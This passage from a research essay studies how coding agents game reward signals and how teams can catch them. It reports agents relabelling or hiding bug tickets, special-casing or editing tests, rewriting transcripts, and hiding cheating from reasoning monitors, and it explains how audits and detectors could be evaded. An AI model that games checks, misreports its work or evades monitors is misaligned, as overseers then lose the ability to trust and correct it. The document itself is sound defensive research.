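The formula assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make a fault more or less likely to be on the other. The estimate is also imprecise because there are so few faults. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the formula that corrects for small numbers. The corrected estimate of the total here is about 97 faults, with a standard error of about 16.

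The table shows how two kinds of tampering affect the comparison.

| What happens to the tracker | Tracker | Support desk | Both | Tracker's coverage | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 12 | 40% | 100 |
| Half of the entries vanish at random | 20 | 30 | 6 | 20% | 100 |
| The agent hides 20 faults that only the tracker knew of | 20 | 30 | 12 | 40% | 50 |

If half of the tracker's entries disappear at random, coverage halves, which exposes the loss, and the estimated total doesn't change. The evidence from one period is fairly strong, because if coverage were still 40%, the tracker would contain six or fewer of the 30 support-desk faults only about 2% of the time.

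If the agent can read the support data, it can leave the 12 shared faults alone and hide 20 of the other 28. Coverage stays at 40%, and the estimated total falls to 50. The agent gains 80 points at 4 points per counted bug, and a team that trusts the comparison will conclude that the software has half as many faults as before. The agent therefore must be kept from reading the support data as well as from changing it.

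Even without access to the support database, the agent can still learn that support knows about a fault from a ticket that quotes a customer, since many tickets start at the support desk. To prevent this, support staff could file tickets on the same form as engineers and leave out the customer's details, while the scoring team keeps a record of who filed each ticket. But then the agent can't easily ask the customer what happened. It could also still guess which faults customers had reported, since they see wrong invoices but rarely see errors in internal reports.

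### When the two lists aren't independent

The independence assumption often fails even when everyone is honest. In French hospital data, the doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for notifying the other registers, according to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*. A case in one source is then more likely to be in the other, so the estimated total is too low. The same bias arises in software when support staff who receive problem reports from users also open tickets for them in the bug tracker.

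Severity can also make the sources dependent. Suppose that 20 of the 100 faults are severe, and the tracker lists all 20 while the support desk knows of ten. Each source also lists 20 of the 80 minor faults, and five of these appear in both. The lists again contain 40 and 30 faults, but they now share 15, so the formula gives 80 instead of 100. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct totals of 20 severe faults and 80 minor ones. Someone other than the agent has to provide the severity ratings.

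Separate estimates help only with the causes of dependence that the team knows about. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work warning that nobody can test the independence of two sources directly. The review of French databases recommends at least three sources, because checking the dependence between two requires a third. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives a minimum of four inspectors.

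### Random audits

A random sample avoids most of this difficulty. Doerfler and colleagues, who work on disease surveillance, point out that the independence condition holds if one source is a random sample drawn without regard to the other. They give the example of a register of breast cancer patients in Atlanta that receives reports of recurrences. In 2022, the register's staff drew 200 patients at random and read their medical records to see whether the cancer had returned.

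In the billing example, the scoring team could pick 25 of the agent's 100 changes at random and have engineers examine each one thoroughly. On average they would find five of the 20 faults. Three of those would already be among the 12 counted bugs and two would be new. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives a formula for this design:

estimated total = faults in the tracker + (new faults in the audit ÷ share of changes audited)

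The estimate is 12 + 2 ÷ 0.25 = 20. If the agent relabels six of the counted bugs, the tracker shows six, the audit finds 3.5 new faults on average, and the average estimate is still 6 + 3.5 ÷ 0.25 = 20. This average is the same whichever faults the agent hides, because the agent can't predict which changes the engineers will examine.

An agent that knew the sample in advance could keep honest records for the 25 sampled changes and hide the rest, so the team has to keep the selection secret. The simplest way is to draw the sample late. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the random sample after voluntary testing has closed for the day, so that selection can't influence who comes forward. The billing team could likewise draw its sample after the 30-day scoring window.

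This method's estimate has a standard error of about five faults, so the team would have to combine several periods to tell 20 faults from 15. The formula also assumes that the engineers find every fault in the changes they examine.

### Planted faults and synthetic reports

The team can also measure how many failures reach the record by planting known faults and counting how many end up as bugs attributed to the agent. In the honest billing example, 12 of every 20 faults do. If only six of 20 planted faults are recorded this way, something has changed, because a count that low would occur less than 1% of the time at the old rate.

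A planted fault must look like the agent's own work, because the agent has no reason to hide a fault that will be blamed on someone else. The team could add a faulty line to one of the agent's changes in a copy of the service that only test customers use. This protects real customers, but the agent may recognise the test accounts or notice in the change history that it didn't write the line. If it then handles planted faults honestly and hides real ones, the measurement will make it look more honest than it is.

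Synthetic reports take less work. A staff member writes to the support desk as a customer, and the team tracks what happens to the ticket. This tests how people and agents handle tickets, but not whether the alerts work. The complaint has to describe a real fault, because an honest agent would correctly close a ticket about an invented one. The random audit can supply faults that engineers have found but no customer has reported.

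Both methods use up engineers' time on problems the company created, and an engineer woken at night by a planted outage may take the next alert less seriously. The team also has to exclude the resulting tickets from the agent's score and remove every planted fault afterwards, because any it misses will stay in the service.

Planted faults are more useful for detecting a change than for estimating a total. If 12 of 20 get through, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Dividing the 12 counted bugs by those rates gives a total of 15 to 33 faults. Planted faults also tend to be simpler than natural ones, so they may get through more often.

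### Police forces judged on recorded crime

For decades, governments set performance targets for the police in England and Wales, including targets for reducing crime. A force could meet a crime target by preventing crimes or by not recording them. *Crime Recording* (2014), a report by the national police inspectorate, HMIC, measured how many reported crimes were missing from police records.

The inspectors checked whether the police had recorded each of 6,880 reported crimes, sampled from all 43 forces. They estimated that the police failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200 concerning rape.

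By contrast, 96% of the crime records the inspectors reviewed were classified correctly. In the terms used for agents, most of the loss looked like suppression rather than reclassification. The police would have done well in an audit that sampled only existing records. The inspectors found the missing crimes because they started from what the public had reported. A software team should likewise start from customers' messages rather than from the tracker.

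England and Wales also have a separate source, the Crime Survey. Interviewers ask people whether they have been victims of crime in the past year and whether the police came to know about it. According to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI*, the survey covers around 31,000 people. For types of crime that both sources cover, statisticians can compare the crimes the police should know about with those they recorded.

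The Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) tracks this ratio over time. After a new recording standard took effect in 2002, the police recorded about nine crimes for every ten that the survey suggested they knew of. By 2012/13 they recorded about seven. The ratio fell further for damage to vehicles (from 1.24 to roughly 0.6) than for domestic burglary (from 0.88 to 0.60). The survey thus indicated a problem before the national inspection confirmed it.

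People disagree about how much of this was deliberate. The Police Foundation blames weaker enforcement of the standard and pressure to show falling crime. A parliamentary committee said there was incontrovertible evidence that targets distorted recording. HMIC looked for proof of dishonest manipulation and found relatively little, although several forces accepted that pressure had affected their recording in the past. It mainly blamed poor supervision and officers who didn't know the rules. We can't tell from the figures who is right, because the rules, the targets and the level of scrutiny all changed over the same years. But both checks worked without anyone having to establish a motive. That is useful with agents, because training can reinforce a habit that nobody intended.

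By the year ending March 2024, the police recorded 63% more crime than the survey's estimate of the crime they knew about, according to ONS, the national statistics office. But the survey's main figures leave out children and businesses, undercount domestic violence and limit how many repeat incidents one person can contribute, so a ratio above 1 doesn't show that the police invented crimes. A software team's support desk and tracker will probably differ for similar reasons, so the team should pay more attention to a change in the ratio than to its level.

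The comparison with coding agents fails in several ways. Police officers record crimes that other people commit, while the agent both introduces bugs and records them, and it can learn to introduce ones that customers don't notice. Most people know when someone has burgled their home, but a customer may never spot a slightly wrong exchange rate. The police had no control over the survey, whereas the agent may build the screen on which customers complain. Some police forces also recorded crime very well, which showed that the others could improve, but copies of one model are likely to share the same habits, so the team may have no copy that records bugs accurately to compare the others with.

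### Reward or audit

A team that has independent reports must decide whether to train on them. Suppose it includes the random audit in the reward. Each counted bug still lowers the score by 4 points, and each new fault that the auditors find lowers it by 16, because they examine only a quarter of the changes. A fault then lowers the score by 4 points on average, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The table shows the average scores for the options considered at the start, under the original penalty and one ten times as high.

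| What the agent does | Actual faults | Score at −4 per fault | Score at −40 per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 20 | 920 | 200 |
| Relabels six counted bugs | 20 | 920 | 200 |
| Prevents half the faults at no cost | 10 | 960 | 600 |
| Prevents half the faults, merges five fewer changes | 10 | 910 | 550 |

Relabelling no longer gains anything. When the score depended on the tracker alone, raising the penalty to 40 points meant that relabelling scored 50 points more than taking extra care. Now taking extra care scores 350 points more than relabelling, so the team can raise the penalty without rewarding concealment.

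But the agent now has a reason to mislead the auditors. If it learns to write comments that make them overlook half of the unrecorded faults, its score at the higher penalty rises from 200 to 360. Relabelling six bugs then adds another 120 points, half of what it was worth before the audit. Similarly, training that penalises support complaints could teach the agent to make the contact form hard to find, or to tell an overcharged customer that the bank will correct the amount in ten days. This is an inference from how training works, and nobody has measured it for coding agents.

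The police inspections show that an audit can distort behaviour once it has consequences. *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024), a review by the statistics regulator, OSR, reports that recording accuracy rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 92.4% in 2021–22 under repeated inspection. The forces OSR spoke to credited the inspections for their improvement. But some adopted the attitude "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us", referring to the inspectorate by its present name, and the inspectorate estimated that several forces were recording too many crimes.

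An agent could respond in the same way if it lost more points on average for an unrecorded fault than for a recorded one. It would open tickets for every harmless oddity, and engineers would have to search for the real faults among them. Deducting 16 points for each unrecorded fault found in a one-in-four audit avoids this, because the average penalty is then the same for both.

Keeping the reports out of training gives the agent no direct reason to influence them. *The Government Response to the Thirteenth Report* (Home Office, 2014) records a similar recommendation from the parliamentary committee, that formal police appraisals should not rest on targets derived from recorded crime alone. The drawback for a training team is that the agent keeps earning points for hidden faults until somebody reads the audit and changes the reward. A team that releases only the versions of the agent that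 do well in the audit is also selecting for good audit results, though far more slowly than training would.

A team can use some independent reports in the reward and hold others out. Reconciliation against the processor's statement and varied outside probes are good candidates for the reward because the agent can't easily influence them. Support complaints are easier to influence and need more caution. The team should keep at least one random audit entirely out of training, done by different engineers on a separate sample. If complaints fall by half while that audit finds as many faults per change as before, the agent has probably learned to stop customers from complaining.

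## Detecting tampering and penalising it in training

An audit can reveal that faults are missing from the tracker, but it doesn't show how they went missing. To find out, the team needs a record of what the agent did. In the billing example, the record would show that the agent's account changed the yen ticket from "bug" to "feature request", and what the agent had read beforehand. The team could correct the ticket and leave it at that, or also penalise the agent in training. A penalty is riskier because the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to stop tampering.

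### Transcripts and signed records

A transcript is a file that lists the commands, edits and results of an agent's session. In many deployments, the software keeps this file on the machine where the agent works. An agent that can write files there can also rewrite the transcript, and a reviewer would then see only the edited version.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh keeps the record of tool calls out of the agent's reach. The agent works in a container, and every tool call goes through a program on the host, the computer that runs the container. The program records each call and its result, then signs the entry by computing a number from it and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check this signature, and the check fails if the entry has changed since it was signed.

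The host also counts the container's attempts to use the network. In the later experiments, it hashes every file after each call, which helps when one command starts a script that changes many files. After the agent finishes, the host stops the container, copies the files and runs tests that the agent has never seen.

The agent can't change the record because it is on the host. The signatures guard against changes by people or programs that handle the record later, provided they don't have the secret key. Ghosh acknowledges that outsiders have to trust that they don't have it.

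A signed entry can prove that the agent relabelled the yen ticket, but someone still has to decide whether the new label is right.

### What a judge and fixed rules caught

Ghosh gave three Claude models impossible tasks from ImpossibleBench, so every pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. All of these passes came on tasks with one altered expected value, where Sonnet's rate was 43%, and none on tasks whose tests contradicted each other. In every cheat, the model wrote a special case into its solution, which is gaming rather than tampering.

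Nine further cheats came from runs whose instructions mentioned a reviewer, bringing the total to 55. A judge model with access to the full record caught all of them. Fixed rules, which looked for signs such as edited test files, network attempts and test values copied into the solution, caught 27 but missed special cases that didn't contain the test's own values. Ghosh predicted before the experiment that the host's record would catch cheats the judge missed, but reports that it did not.

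The judge and the rules each flagged five of 202 honest passes. Most of these flags had a real basis. In three of the judge's five, the agent had adapted its code to a faulty test in a task that was supposed to be sound. The rules' five flags were all for attempts to use the network.

The judge did equally well when it read only the agent's final report, because the agents named the special case in all 55 reports when asked what they had changed and what the user should know. Without the question, Sonnet and Opus didn't mention it in any of their 52 cheats. An agent that loses points for admitting a special case might stop admitting it, but the study didn't test this.

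Older judge models missed many of the cheats on ImpossibleBench's large repositories. Ghosh's judge was newer and only had to read a single short function, so its perfect score may not hold for a pull request that touches dozens of files. The judge was also a copy of Sonnet, the model that committed 47 of the 55 cheats.

The action record showed some edits that didn't appear in the final files. In three of Sonnet's runs, the agent disabled the impossible assertion, ran the tests, and restored the assertion in its next call. The agent ended up cheating in one of those runs. An engineer might make the same temporary edit to find out whether the other tests pass, so the edit alone doesn't prove bad intent.

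In nine runs of a pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the agent edited a contradictory test and declared the task done. It disclosed the edit in all nine reports, though its actions alone looked like a false claim of success.

The cheats also came early, with the median at the agent's fourth turn. In 16 of the 55, the agent wrote the special case before running any tests. A long streak of failures didn't predict cheating any better than chance, so a monitor that waits for one would miss much of the cheating. Ghosh did this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating on new data.

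### One-sentence notices

Adding one sentence to the instructions prevented most of the cheating. The table shows the results for Sonnet on the same 60 impossible tasks.

| Sentence added | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work and test results | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

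Sonnet solved 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks under every notice, compared with 29 without one, so the notices didn't greatly reduce its performance on ordinary work. The plain instruction worked best even though it didn't mention an observer. This suggests that the notices worked at least partly by reminding the model what its user wanted, rather than through the threat of being caught. A single clarifying sentence also stopped the cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment. Ghosh didn't test an unrelated sentence for comparison, and says the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

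A warning might only move the cheating to places the agent believes nobody is watching. To test this, Ghosh told Sonnet that the session was recorded but gave it an extra command-line tool, falsely described as private. Sonnet cheated on four of 60 tasks with the private tool available, on six with the recording notice alone, and on 24 with neither. It wrote none of the four cheats through the private tool. The experiment was large enough to rule out a full return of the cheating but would probably have missed a return half that size.

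The model received no reward for cheating during the experiment. If a training team rewarded passes on such tasks thousands of times, the model could learn that the notice has no consequences. Ghosh warns that the effect may not persist under training pressure.

### When the agent can edit its transcript

Ghosh studied transcript tampering in two experiments. In the first, eight fixed scripts played the part of agents, and no language model was involved. One script read a planted password that was off limits, sent it out, and then rewrote the transcript to hide this. A simple keyword checker, standing in for a judge, found the theft in the original transcript but not in the rewritten one. The signed record still contained the hidden calls. When Ghosh deleted them from a copy of that record, verification failed.

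The same checker also caught the theft in an unsigned copy of the transcript kept on the host. Detection in this demonstration therefore depended on where the record was stored, while the signatures made later changes to it visible. Ghosh scripted the attack, so the demonstration shows that it is possible but not that a model would attempt it.

In the second experiment, Sonnet never edited its transcript in 40 runs, even in the half where the instructions named the file and said a reviewer would read it. The true rate could still be as high as 8.8%. Sonnet didn't open the transcript's folder in any run, so it seems to have overlooked the opportunity rather than declined it. It cheated in only one of the 40 runs, so it seldom had anything to hide.

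The judge and the signed record complemented each other here. The judge caught the one cheat, which the automatic scorer missed, but it overlooked an attempted connection that the host's network counter caught. In five runs, Sonnet wrote a report before running the tests, saying that they had passed. It corrected each report after the tests failed, so only the action record preserved the earlier claim.

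*Truthgate*'s only author, Ghosh, also developed the signing software. The paper covers one company's models and small tasks, none of which involved a bug tracker or an alert. The experiments on notices and transcripts used only Sonnet. However, Ghosh fixed the main predictions in advance and published the ones that failed.

### Giving the agent a way to report a defect

An agent faced with a faulty test may cheat because the instructions leave it no acceptable way to stop. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether a tool for reporting the defect would help. The tasks were nine programming-contest problems with faulty checkers, most of which rejected valid answers, typically by accepting only one particular solution when the problem allowed several.

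Eight models from five developers attempted each problem five times under each of four conditions, for 360 runs per condition. Some runs included the reporting tool, which sent a structured report to a human reviewer, and some included a written policy against cheating. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed the test files, even if its solution was correct.

| Condition | Runs with hard-coded answers | Runs with changed test files | Total share of runs |
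|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 35 | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 32 | 22 | 15.0% |
| Policy | 12 | 23 | 9.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool | 4 | 15 | 5.3% |

Together, the policy and tool reduced hard-coding by 92%, but reduced changes to test files, the behaviour closest to tampering, by only 57%. Six of the eight models stopped cheating altogether, and all 19 remaining cases came from the other two, both Gemini models. The models found about as many correct solutions with the policy and tool as without them. A one-line instruction against cheating, tested separately, left the cheating rate at 16.9%.

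The prompts that offered the reporting tool also called reporting "a normal and expected part of responsible operation" and told the agent to prefer it to gaming the tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of having somewhere to report. The wording changed again when Gomez combined the tool with the policy. The study left out six models that had cheated in fewer than 8% of their screening runs, and it used nine problems, which are too few to show how well the result generalises.

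Agents filed 154 reports, and 153 correctly identified the defect. But every problem on which the agents had the tool was defective. Gomez ran nine sound problems only without the tool, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would blame a sound test for rejecting their own faulty code, which is the mistake a test owner would worry about most.

The reports contained information that the team would otherwise have missed. When agents had the tool, a judge model found an accurate description of the defect in their visible reasoning or code comments in 38.2% of runs, and in 48.3% when the reports were also counted. Across the whole study, agents raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or comments in 797 of 1,800 runs, but in their submitted answers in only 213.

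### When a report costs points

In Gomez's experiment, the agent faced no penalty for reporting. The combined prompt even included a statement that escalating a task didn't count as failing it. But the billing agent loses the full 4 points if it reports a fault in code it has already merged. If it says nothing, the fault has a 60% chance of being counted as a bug, for an average loss of 2.4 points, so training would favour silence.

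The scoring team could deduct fewer points for faults that the agent reports itself. Suppose it deducts 2 points. The agent then gets 10 points for a sound change, 8 for a faulty one that it reports, and an average of 7.6 for a faulty one that it hides. That is the right order, but tampering can make hiding a fault score higher than reporting it. If the agent also relabels half of its counted bugs, it loses only 1.2 points on average for a hidden fault and gets 8.8 instead of the 8 it would get for reporting it.

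Under the random audit described in the previous section, reporting a fault again earns more than hiding it. The agent loses 4 points on average for every unreported fault, whether or not it relabels the ticket, so silence earns 6 points and reporting still earns 8. In theory, a reporting channel can therefore work under a downstream score if the agent loses fewer points by reporting a fault than by hiding it, but nobody has tested this on a trained agent.

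The penalty needs to be larger to deter the agent from merging a fault it has already noticed. Even with the audit, merging the fault earns 6 points, while stopping to report it earns nothing. With a penalty of 40 points per fault, merging it quietly would lose 30 points on average, so stopping would be the better choice.

Rewarding the agent for reporting its own faults would be a mistake, because it could create more faults to earn more reward. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, recall that the Hanoi government paid citizens for rat tails in 1902, and people began farming rats. Rewarding the agent for finding defects in tests that someone else wrote is safer. According to Gomez, OpenAI named difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as one of the patterns behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI proposed training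 with graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

Reports about other agents' work also need checking. Gomez cites experiments by Ye and Steinhardt (2026) in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. The billing agent could report its own fault as another team's, which would have the same effect as reassigning the ticket.

### Penalising the agent's reasoning

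A team that catches an agent cheating can fix the weakness it exploited, penalise the agent, or both. If the habit is left alone, it may affect the agent's behaviour outside the task. Ghosh cites MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) as finding that cheating learned in real production coding environments can generalise to broader misbehaviour. Denison and colleagues' checklist experiment showed a narrower form of this, in which a model went from falsifying a checklist to rewriting its own reward.

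Baker and colleagues first used detection to find weaknesses in the training setup. While training a new OpenAI reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it acts, they had an older model, GPT-4o, monitor its coding work. The new model found two ways to avoid running the tests properly, and both spread to nearly every task. The monitor caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the new model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs. The team repaired the weaknesses, and the cheating fell sharply.

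The reasoning was so informative because the agent often stated its plan openly. Baker and colleagues then tested what happens when an agent loses its reward for such statements. They trained a less advanced model on coding tasks in which it could edit the tests, although the prompt prohibited this. They counted a run as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. One version of the agent had only to pass the tests to earn the reward. The other also had to avoid triggering a monitor that read its reasoning.

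The ordinary agent cheated increasingly often during training, but its reasoning described the cheating, and late in training the monitor caught almost every case. The penalised agent cheated less and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it late in training. Its reasoning described plausible repairs, but the agent then edited a test to make it pass trivially.

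The researchers could see this only because restoring the tests gave them a separate measure of cheating. A team relying on the monitor alone would have seen flagged runs fall to nearly zero and concluded that the problem was solved. The detector in the REALab experiments failed in a similar way when an agent trained against it.

Early in training, the penalised agent wrote more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the number of cheats that got past the monitor began to rise. A team with a reliable measure of cheating could stop in time, but Baker and colleagues point out that such a measure may not exist for more complex tasks. They suggest not penalising the reasoning, so that it stays useful for monitoring, even if the resulting model performs slightly worse.

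By design, the monitor in this experiment saw only the agent's reasoning. A monitor that also saw the edits would have had a good chance of noticing a test that always passes. The result therefore shows that an agent can learn to keep signs of cheating out of its reasoning while it continues to cheat, but not that it could deceive a monitor that sees all the evidence. Even fixing the weaknesses that agents exploit may favour concealment slightly, because a team fixes only those its monitor finds. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this effect.

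### A penalty that suppressed cheating

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different kind of detector in *HACKTRACE*. A small classifier reads the agent's internal states, the numbers a language model computes as it writes each piece of text, and produces a score ψ between 0 and 1 for how likely the agent is to be taking a shortcut. They trained the classifier to recognise attempted shortcuts, including failed ones, because otherwise an agent that deletes one failing test but still fails another would count as honest.

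They then trained the model Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems with the reward

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The table gives results on new problems for agents whose training included some tests with wrong expected values. Another judge model, GPT-5.4, decided which passes were cheats.

| Penalty weight λ | Cheats as a share of passes | Honest passes as a share of attempts |
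|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The weight of 0.5 failed because cheating was still rewarded. The detector gave successful cheats a score of about 0.88, so they earned 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, while an honest failure earned slightly less than zero. At a weight of 1, a successful cheat still earned about 0.1. At a weight of 10, the same detector score would have reduced the reward by 8.8 points, far more than the reward for passing. With longer training, cheating also disappeared at a weight of 1, but it persisted at 0.5.

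An honest pass wasn't always correct. With strong penalties, 16% to 17% of attempts were honest and also passed the hidden tests, up from 3% to 6% without a penalty.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a penalty from a detector based on the words and word pairs in the finished code. The agent learned to write its shortcuts in wording that the detector no longer flagged. By the later stages of training, 46% of passes were cheats, and the detector scored 339 of 344 of them below 0.5. The internal-state detector, which was not used in that training, flagged 96% of the same cheats.

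Like reading internal states, a simple detector that checked the code's structure and looked for expected answers copied into it remained effective. It kept cheating to 1.2% of passes over a similar period. The agent could change its comments and word choices, but a solution that returns stored answers has to contain them in some form. This may be the main reason the two text-based detectors performed differently, though the researchers didn't test it directly.

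### Why the two penalties worked differently

The experiments on reasoning and internal states differed in too many ways to show which detector is better.

| | Penalty on reasoning | Penalty on internal states |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could cheat with | Edits to the tests | Special cases and stored answers, since the tests were read-only |
| What the prompt said | Don't edit the tests | Shortcuts are acceptable |
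| How the researchers measured cheating | Restoring the original tests | A judge model that also saw results on hidden tests |
| Result | Less cheating, almost all of it undetected | Cheats fell to 1–5% of passes under strong penalties |

One plausible explanation is that an agent can edit a test without writing down its plan, so it can reword the plan and still make the edit. The internal states come from the same computation that produces the shortcut, so they may be harder to change without changing the behaviour. But Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to evade detectors of this kind. Their penalty experiments used only one small model and at most 360 training steps, and they didn't try attacks designed to fool the detector.

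The prompts also made detection easier than it would be in normal use. They told the agent to pass by any means necessary and, when the tests were read-only, that recognising the examples and printing the expected answers was acceptable. An agent with that permission has no reason to hide the shortcut, and 93% of the cheating solutions named it in a comment. Without the permission, shortcuts fell from about 22% of runs to 0.9%. But when the agent could edit the tests, removing the words "by any means necessary" didn't reduce the rate, which was 16.3% with them and 19.5% without.

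Tampering is harder to detect in billing tickets than in any of these tasks. A shortcut in code contains something that an honest solution doesn't need, such as a stored answer, but relabelling the yen ticket is the same action whether it is tampering or an honest correction. An agent penalised using a detector trained on label changes alone would mostly learn to leave the tracker untouched, including the mistakes in it.

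### What penalties cost honest agents

False alarms can teach an agent to submit nothing. Jiang and colleagues compared their penalty with one based on a probe. The probe adds a question about honesty and a fixed answer of "Yes" to the agent's finished work, then reads the model's internal states after that answer. In the ordinary tasks, at a penalty weight of 10, one version of this probe deducted an average of about 2 points from honest passes, which were worth only 1 point each. By the end of the longer runs, 90% of the agent's submissions were empty and 2% of its attempts were honest passes. Its cheating rate was zero, so the training would have looked successful by that measure alone.

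The researchers avoided most of this decline by retraining the probe on more complete labels. A false-alarm rate measured before training can't rule out the problem, because the agent's code and the scores both change as the agent learns.

A weak detector makes false alarms more harmful, because the penalty has to be larger to deter tampering. In the billing example, relabelling six bugs at 40 points each gains the agent 240 points, minus 1 point for effort. If the team catches one attempt in ten, the agent still gains 215 points on average before any penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 2,150 points. If the detector also wrongly flags 2.5% of honest label corrections, the agent loses about 54 points on average for each batch of them, more than it gains from five merged changes. If the detector catches 95% of attempts, a penalty of 13 points is enough, and the same false-alarm rate reduces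 an honest agent's score by 0.3 points per batch on average.

For tickets and alerts, the team could base the penalty on what an engineer finds in the software, and use the agent's reasoning and signed actions only to choose which edits to inspect. Training would still put some pressure on the agent to produce reasoning that attracts fewer inspections, because fewer inspections would mean fewer penalties. Inspecting some edits at random reduces that pressure and shows how much tampering the monitor misses. The team should also keep at least one detector out of training, as was done with the internal-state detector that exposed the reworded shortcuts.
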